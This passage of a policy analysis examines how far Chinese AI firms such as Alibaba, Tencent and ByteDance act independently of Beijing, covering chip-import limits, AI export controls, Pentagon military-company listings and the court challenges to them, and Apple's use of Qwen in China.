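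Washington is the immediate cause of the change, and Reuters' sources do not describe a new Chinese order to move the budgets. But Beijing's import policy made the companies more vulnerable to Washington's actions. If Tencent could bring 100,000 H200s into the mainland, it would depend less on rented machines abroad. Some of the money going to Chinese chipmakers may therefore result indirectly from Beijing's decisions, though it's hard to say how much.

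### Travel by AI staff

Beijing has also restricted foreign travel by AI staff and their families. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported limits on travel abroad by senior AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it reported that authorities had started telling some leading AI figures that their spouses and children needed approval even for short trips abroad, according to *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper group Sing Tao (星島日報). The AI figures included founders of well-known start-ups and heads of important companies, and officials planned to extend the requirement to more people.

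New State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export controls and may endanger its technological security. The rules are public, but the approval system for Alibaba's staff is known only through unnamed sources. ByteDance and Tencent employees may well face similar limits, though the Sing Tao account doesn't name either company.

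An executive at a Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao that he and colleagues with access to secrets had faced travel limits for years, and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He said his wife and children could still travel, and his children could apply to study abroad. So the family rule doesn't seem to cover everyone whose own travel is restricted.

Alibaba's view of the travel restrictions is unknown. The restrictions make it harder for its researchers to attend conferences or meet foreign partners, but they also make it harder for foreign competitors to hire them. They are therefore a poor test of whether Alibaba can resist Beijing, although they do reduce the freedom of the people who build its models.

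### From closed meetings to a published export rule

In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law. After this precedent, companies and their foreign buyers can't assume that moving headquarters abroad puts technology developed in China beyond Beijing's reach, or that a completed deal will last.

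In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, including unreleased ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people who described the talks. According to one of them, officials also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

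The officials worried partly about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They feared that Washington might use it against China. If Chinese developers built something similar, Beijing might not want foreigners to have it either.

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries then formally proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Soon after Trump's TikTok order of August 2020, the ministries had added personalised recommendation technology to the same catalogue, giving Beijing a say over any sale by ByteDance that included TikTok's algorithm.

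The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The ban would cover AI that generates and mutates malicious code. It would also cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of AI agents used in defence or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporters would need a licence.

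The exemptions depend on whether the technology itself leaves China. A foreign business that uses Qwen through an API, a connection to a model on the provider's servers, receives answers but not the model. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that API calls therefore fall outside the controls, as do apps, websites and online software subscriptions. Small versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export because the model's files would leave the country, but a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

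Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt, so the draft wouldn't affect Qwen models that people have already downloaded. Alibaba would need a licence for any future open release that contained restricted technology, but the spokesperson said this would be automatic, with approval essentially as soon as the company files. Companies' own computing centres abroad, foreign chip manufacturing and joint research would also get automatic licences. Alibaba could therefore keep selling access to its models and publishing most of them. Reuters noted in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the government would still learn more about what was leaving the country.

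Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have come out by early December. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must name the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. The notice requires registration but doesn't mention a separate approval.

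The October draft is milder than the ideas Reuters' sources described in July. The companies may have argued successfully for the exemptions, since they sell their models abroad and use open releases to win developers. But officials have their own reasons to want Chinese models used abroad, and accounts of the meetings don't include what Alibaba or ByteDance asked for.

### Instruments of the state, or companies working within limits

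The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai make a strong general case that private Chinese companies can't be separated from state policy. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), they argue that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic development and has blurred the line between state and private business. Foreign governments respond by treating private Chinese companies as possible agents of the state, and their restrictions give Beijing more reason to tighten control.

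They were writing before ChatGPT, but much of their account fits what has happened in AI since. Beijing has kept Chinese companies from buying chips they could afford, to protect Chinese chipmakers. It also decides when some of Alibaba's senior researchers can travel. The American rule on overseas computing is pushing the companies towards the suppliers Beijing favours, which looks like the spiral they describe.

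Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, finds that academics, companies and mid-level officials shape much of the content of China's AI rules, and that the leadership doesn't simply hand them down. The chatbot rules support his finding, because their exemption for research was added after the draft of April 2023. On this view, Beijing sets limits, and the companies decide what to research and sell within them.

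The companies' behaviour also offers some support for this. They have chosen different chip suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance each publish some models while keeping others closed. Wu gave his warning about Alibaba's data-centre target because chips were short, and Tencent may spend less overall in 2027. If officials had given the companies a common investment plan, their choices would probably be more alike.

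Someone who agrees with Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai could reply that choosing a supplier means little when the state has already ruled out the best one. A chip shortage also limits how large a model a company can train and how often it can try again. Moonshot, another Chinese AI developer, has warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Washington would be the cause of that loss, but a shortage imposed by Beijing would do the same kind of damage.

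The H200 dispute tests both views because the companies and the state wanted different things. The evidence favours Pearson and her colleagues on who wins such a conflict. The companies had the money and the American licences but got only a small part of what they had asked for. There is little sign that any of them protested publicly.

But the companies' needs also changed Beijing's policy. Feng quotes analysts who called the July easing a "middle-ground solution" to relieve a shortage of computing power for training. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told her that Chinese chips were unlikely to make up the shortage soon. Beijing let in a few H200s and signalled that it would approve a weaker Nvidia chip, which suggests that it cares about the companies' success as well as self-sufficiency.

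The order was also narrow. Officials restricted which chips the companies could import and said they would prefer Chinese chips for inference. The available accounts don't show officials telling Alibaba what to train or ByteDance which research to drop. Calling the companies instruments of the state implies that Beijing uses them to carry out its own projects, and its power to block purchases is weak evidence of that.

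Export controls alone are even weaker evidence of state control. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Few people would conclude from this that the US government runs Anthropic's research. The comparison has limits, because an American company can challenge an order in court or criticise it in public at much less risk than a Chinese one.

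The export catalogue may eventually provide a clearer test of independence than the chip decisions. Alibaba has commercial reasons to publish strong models, and under the draft it would automatically get a licence to do so. If officials refused it a licence for a model they considered dangerous, they would be overruling the company about its own research, which the H200 ban did not do.

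## US claims of military ties and the dispute over Apple's use of Qwen

The Pentagon has put Tencent and Alibaba on the 1260H list, its list of "Chinese military companies", and the White House has accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets. These claims of affiliation are more serious than anything in the chip dispute. The legal definition of a "Chinese military company" is much wider than the name suggests and includes companies that don't work for the army.

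### Who counts as a Chinese military company

A company can only go on the list if it does some kind of commercial business and operates in the United States, directly or indirectly. It must also meet one of two tests. The first is a link to any of several Chinese state bodies. *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes the part of the statute that names them. They include the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the Ministry of State Security, but also mainly civilian bodies such as the industry ministry and the state-assets commission, which supervises the largest state-owned companies. The statute doesn't name the CAC, so the golden share its fund holds in an Alibaba subsidiary wouldn't be enough to meet this test.

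The link can be ownership, control or acting as an agent. In December 2024 Congress added affiliation, which it defined as being "in close formal or informal association" with one of these bodies, so a company can qualify without having a state shareholder or taking orders from the state.

The second test is whether a company contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion, the policy of using civilian firms for military ends and military firms for civilian ones. Taking state aid through the military's industrial planning system or being affiliated with the industry ministry can count as contributing. O'Keeffe (2026) points out in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* that the Pentagon could in theory cite this policy to list almost any Chinese company with an American presence.

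Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy their goods and services through a contractor, except for components (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). Listing doesn't by itself impose sanctions or forbid Americans to trade with the company (Morrison Foerster, *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List*, 2026), so an American business can still use Qwen.

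A separate Treasury list is a bigger threat to Alibaba than the Pentagon's, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Americans can't buy or sell the shares of companies on the Treasury list. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), the president must now report to Congress every two years on whether any company on the Pentagon's list belongs on the Treasury's too.

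### How Tencent and Alibaba got on the list

The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent called this a mistake, said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier, and has sought removal since. John McEntee, a Tencent lobbyist and former senior official in Trump's White House, told O'Keeffe that the Pentagon's logic would make Ford and GM American military companies. The Pentagon kept Tencent on the list in June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) contains the Pentagon's only public explanation, which is that Tencent is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", and doesn't identify a unit, project or product.

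In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese government and military access to customer data, and that its staff had passed the PLA information about previously unknown software flaws. Alibaba called the claims completely false, and the newspaper said it couldn't verify them. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, repeats the accusation about software flaws but adds no evidence.

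On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it about an hour later. O'Keeffe reports that White House officials objected because the Pentagon had removed two Chinese memory-chip makers from the list. They thought this would wrongly suggest that the two were no longer a threat, especially just before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. The withdrawal therefore isn't evidence that the Pentagon doubted its case against Alibaba. When the Pentagon published the list again on 8 June, it had restored the chipmakers and kept Alibaba.

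ByteDance isn't among the 188 listed entities.

### Is a regulator an affiliate?

The Pentagon gives two grounds for listing Alibaba. It says the company is "indirectly affiliated" with the state-assets commission, and that it contributes to the defence industry because it is affiliated with the industry ministry. The notice uses the same wording for the search company Baidu and the AI company SenseTime.

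Alibaba's entry doesn't mention the PLA. If the White House memo was right, direct help to the military would have been the obvious ground for including the company. Officials may have thought the evidence too weak, or may have wanted to keep it secret, since the law lets the government show classified evidence to a judge in private.

Alibaba sued the US Defense Department on 23 June in federal court in California. "A regulator is not an affiliate," its lawyers wrote, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026). They argued that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the industry ministry. They also said Alibaba has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the state-assets commission.

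The argument about the ministry is weaker if Alibaba did more than comply with regulation, and its cloud division was also a partner in the ministry's system for sharing information about cyber threats. In late 2021 the division's engineers found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, and told the software's American maintainers first. The ministry suspended the partnership for six months because Alibaba hadn't promptly reported the flaw to it. The partnership suggests the relationship was closer than ordinary regulation. But the engineers followed normal international practice and Alibaba was punished for it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the company simply serves the state.

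Alibaba's denial of any tie to the state-assets commission is also open to some doubt. In 2015 it set up a satellite-positioning company, Qianxun, with Norinco, an arms maker owned by the commission. Qianxun sells civilian services, and a joint venture with Norinco isn't a relationship with Norinco's owner in the ordinary sense. It might still be what the Pentagon means by "indirectly affiliated", although the public notice doesn't mention Qianxun. Having an independent board doesn't rule out affiliation, because the law doesn't require an affiliate to be under anyone's control.

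### The evidence the courts want

Three August 2026 rulings in cases brought by other companies give some idea of how well the Pentagon's reasons would hold up in court. On 7 August Judge James Boasberg blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, while the case continues. The Pentagon had claimed that a state-owned aircraft maker's fund held 5.32% of WuXi, but that figure was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi stock. By WuXi's calculation, the fund owned about 0.001% of the company.

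The rest of the Pentagon's case relied on drug studies at hospitals linked to the PLA or to universities under China's defence-science agency. WuXi was only a third-party laboratory in these studies. The same document listed the University of Michigan in a more central role, and Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's reasoning could make Michigan a Chinese military company too. The Pentagon can list WuXi again if it describes the evidence accurately and explains why it meets the test, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

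Boasberg also doubted that "indirect affiliation" is a valid ground. In the statute, the words "directly or indirectly" most naturally apply to ownership and control, and affiliation already includes informal ties. He didn't need to decide the question, but it matters to Tencent and Alibaba because indirect affiliation is the Pentagon's entire public case against Tencent and half of its case against Alibaba.

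The Pentagon did better a week later against the drone maker DJI. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the threshold for sufficient evidence "is not high". China's state planning agency, which also rationed Nvidia's H200, had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "national enterprise technology centres". The court accepted that recognition, along with a news article saying such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks, as enough to infer that DJI was knowingly receiving aid through the military's planning system. Many large Chinese technology companies could probably be caught by a test like that even if they had never sold anything to the military.

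DJI also complained that the Pentagon hadn't listed Volkswagen or Nissan, which it said had the same status. The court replied that the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every similar company before listing one. ByteDance's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it has no military ties.

But the court sent back the finding that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon must prove a contribution separately, so the court assumed this without deciding it. If that reading is right, the Pentagon couldn't rely on Alibaba's affiliation with the industry ministry alone. DJI remains on the list, as DroneLife (2026) reports.

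On 18 August the same appeals court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. This should help Alibaba, which also says the process was unfair, although the judge in California doesn't have to follow an appeals court in Washington.

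In its own case, Alibaba has won a reprieve from a lobbying ban tied to the Pentagon's list, but not removal from the list. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from contracting with companies whose lobbyists work for a listed firm. Lobbyists had to choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors, and all of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). Alibaba argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech.

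On 26 October Judge Eumi Lee granted a preliminary injunction against that rule as it applies to Alibaba, so the Pentagon can't refuse a company a contract just because the company's lobbyists also represent Alibaba. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba stays on the list and is still challenging its listing in court. The limits on Pentagon purchases from Alibaba also remain.

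### What the Chinese military uses

A court could strike down the listing because the Pentagon explained it badly, even if Alibaba did work with the PLA. It could also uphold the listing based on ordinary subsidies. Evidence of what the military does with the companies' technology would be more useful than a ruling for judging their independence.

Military use of an open-weight model is weak evidence that the company that made it has military ties. Alibaba, for example, may never know who has downloaded Qwen. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at PLA-linked institutes had built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but that doesn't make Meta part of the PLA. A sale of cloud services is stronger evidence, because the seller has a contract, gets paid and can usually cut the customer off. Joint work in which a company's engineers build or adapt something for a military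 purpose would be stronger still.

Most of the public evidence is of the weakest kind, and more of it concerns DeepSeek than these three companies. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Qwen. That one notice doesn't necessarily mean Alibaba sold anything, since a contractor could have installed the free version. FDD's example of the military using a language model also involves DeepSeek, in military hospitals. The evidence on Tencent's and ByteDance's models seems even thinner.

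The PLA doesn't advertise its secret purchases, so there is probably more use than the notices show. Some of it may well involve paid cloud services. The White House's allegation about software flaws would be evidence of real cooperation if true, but outsiders can't check it. Such information can also reach the security services less directly. Since 2021 companies in China have had to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares these reports with the Ministry of State Security. Alibaba could therefore help Chinese hackers by obeying a general rule, without working with the PLA.

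### Qwen on Chinese iPhones

Apple needed a local partner for its AI features in China because OpenAI, its partner elsewhere, doesn't operate there. It considered Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent before apparently settling on Alibaba. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) reports that Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that iPhones would use his company's AI.

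That May, the New York Times reported that officials from the White House and the House China committee had questioned Apple's executives about the deal. They asked what data Apple would share with Alibaba and what commitments it would make under Chinese law. The Times reported that the executives couldn't answer most of the questions at the committee's meeting. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s AI partnership with Alibaba raises alarms in Washington* quotes Greg Allen, an AI policy expert in Washington, who didn't want American companies "helping Chinese companies run faster".

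Officials worried that Alibaba would get access to users' data. Alibaba would have to receive users' requests if the model ran on its servers, but a model running on the phone needn't send it anything. The users in question are in China, where a company owned by a provincial government has run Apple's iCloud storage since 2018, so the deal would add to what the Chinese authorities could demand, though probably not by much.

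Apple's AI in China will be censored whether or not Apple works with Alibaba, because the CAC's rules would apply to any partner's model and to Apple's own. Bloomberg reported in early 2025 that Apple planned to run its own models on the phone, with Alibaba's software checking and altering their answers. If that is still the design, Apple would be paying Alibaba partly to censor those answers.

The most credible concern is that the deal would help Alibaba improve its models. Requests from millions of iPhone users would be valuable for training, and Apple's business would bring Alibaba money and prestige. Whether Alibaba can train on those requests depends on contract terms that neither company has made public.

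The plan cleared its main legal hurdle in China with the CAC filing of July 2026. Alibaba's listing a month earlier didn't prevent this because the list doesn't prohibit such partnerships. It is still unclear how much of the service relies on Qwen.

American companies that use Chinese models in the US have come under similar pressure. In April 2026 the House homeland security and China committees opened an inquiry into models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and others. Their chairmen wrote to Airbnb, which had said it used Qwen for customer service because the model was "fast and cheap". They claimed that such companies are importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

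That goes well beyond the announcement's evidence. The announcement cites federal tests in which Chinese models repeated the Party's positions far more often than American models did, which is a good reason not to rely on Qwen for Chinese history. It also accuses Chinese developers of illicitly training on the outputs of American models, but a company could do that purely to save money. The data risk again depends on how the model is deployed. If Airbnb runs a downloaded Qwen on servers that Alibaba doesn't control, its customers' messages needn't reach Alibaba.

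### Does intelligence law make every company an arm of the state?

Many American officials would say that these details hardly matter, because Chinese law obliges any company to help the intelligence services. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights. Anyone who obstructs their work risks up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution.

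The phrase "in accordance with law" is not very reassuring, though defenders of Chinese companies sometimes argue that it limits what the agencies can ask for. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in a 2019 paper on Huawei that the wording of such statutes matters little when companies have no real way to resist the government in court. American law can also compel companies to hand over data in secret, but Yahoo fought such an order in 2008 and lost, and Apple publicly refused to unlock a phone for the FBI in 2016. There seems to be no public case of a large Chinese technology company doing anything similar. Because requests are secret, outsiders can't tell how often the agencies make them or whether companies ever quietly refuse.

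So Beijing could very probably get Alibaba's help if it were determined to. That is a good reason for a foreign government to keep sensitive data off Alibaba's cloud, whatever the company's intentions. It is much weaker evidence that Alibaba has helped the PLA. The duty to help applies to every organisation in China, including Apple's and Tesla's subsidiaries there, so it isn't evidence that Alibaba is closer to the intelligence services than they are.

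The law also gives Beijing less power over a model once someone has downloaded it, because Alibaba doesn't receive the user's conversations and so can't hand them over. The intelligence services would have had to get something harmful into the model before its release. Outside researchers could look for it in the released model, though they might not find it.
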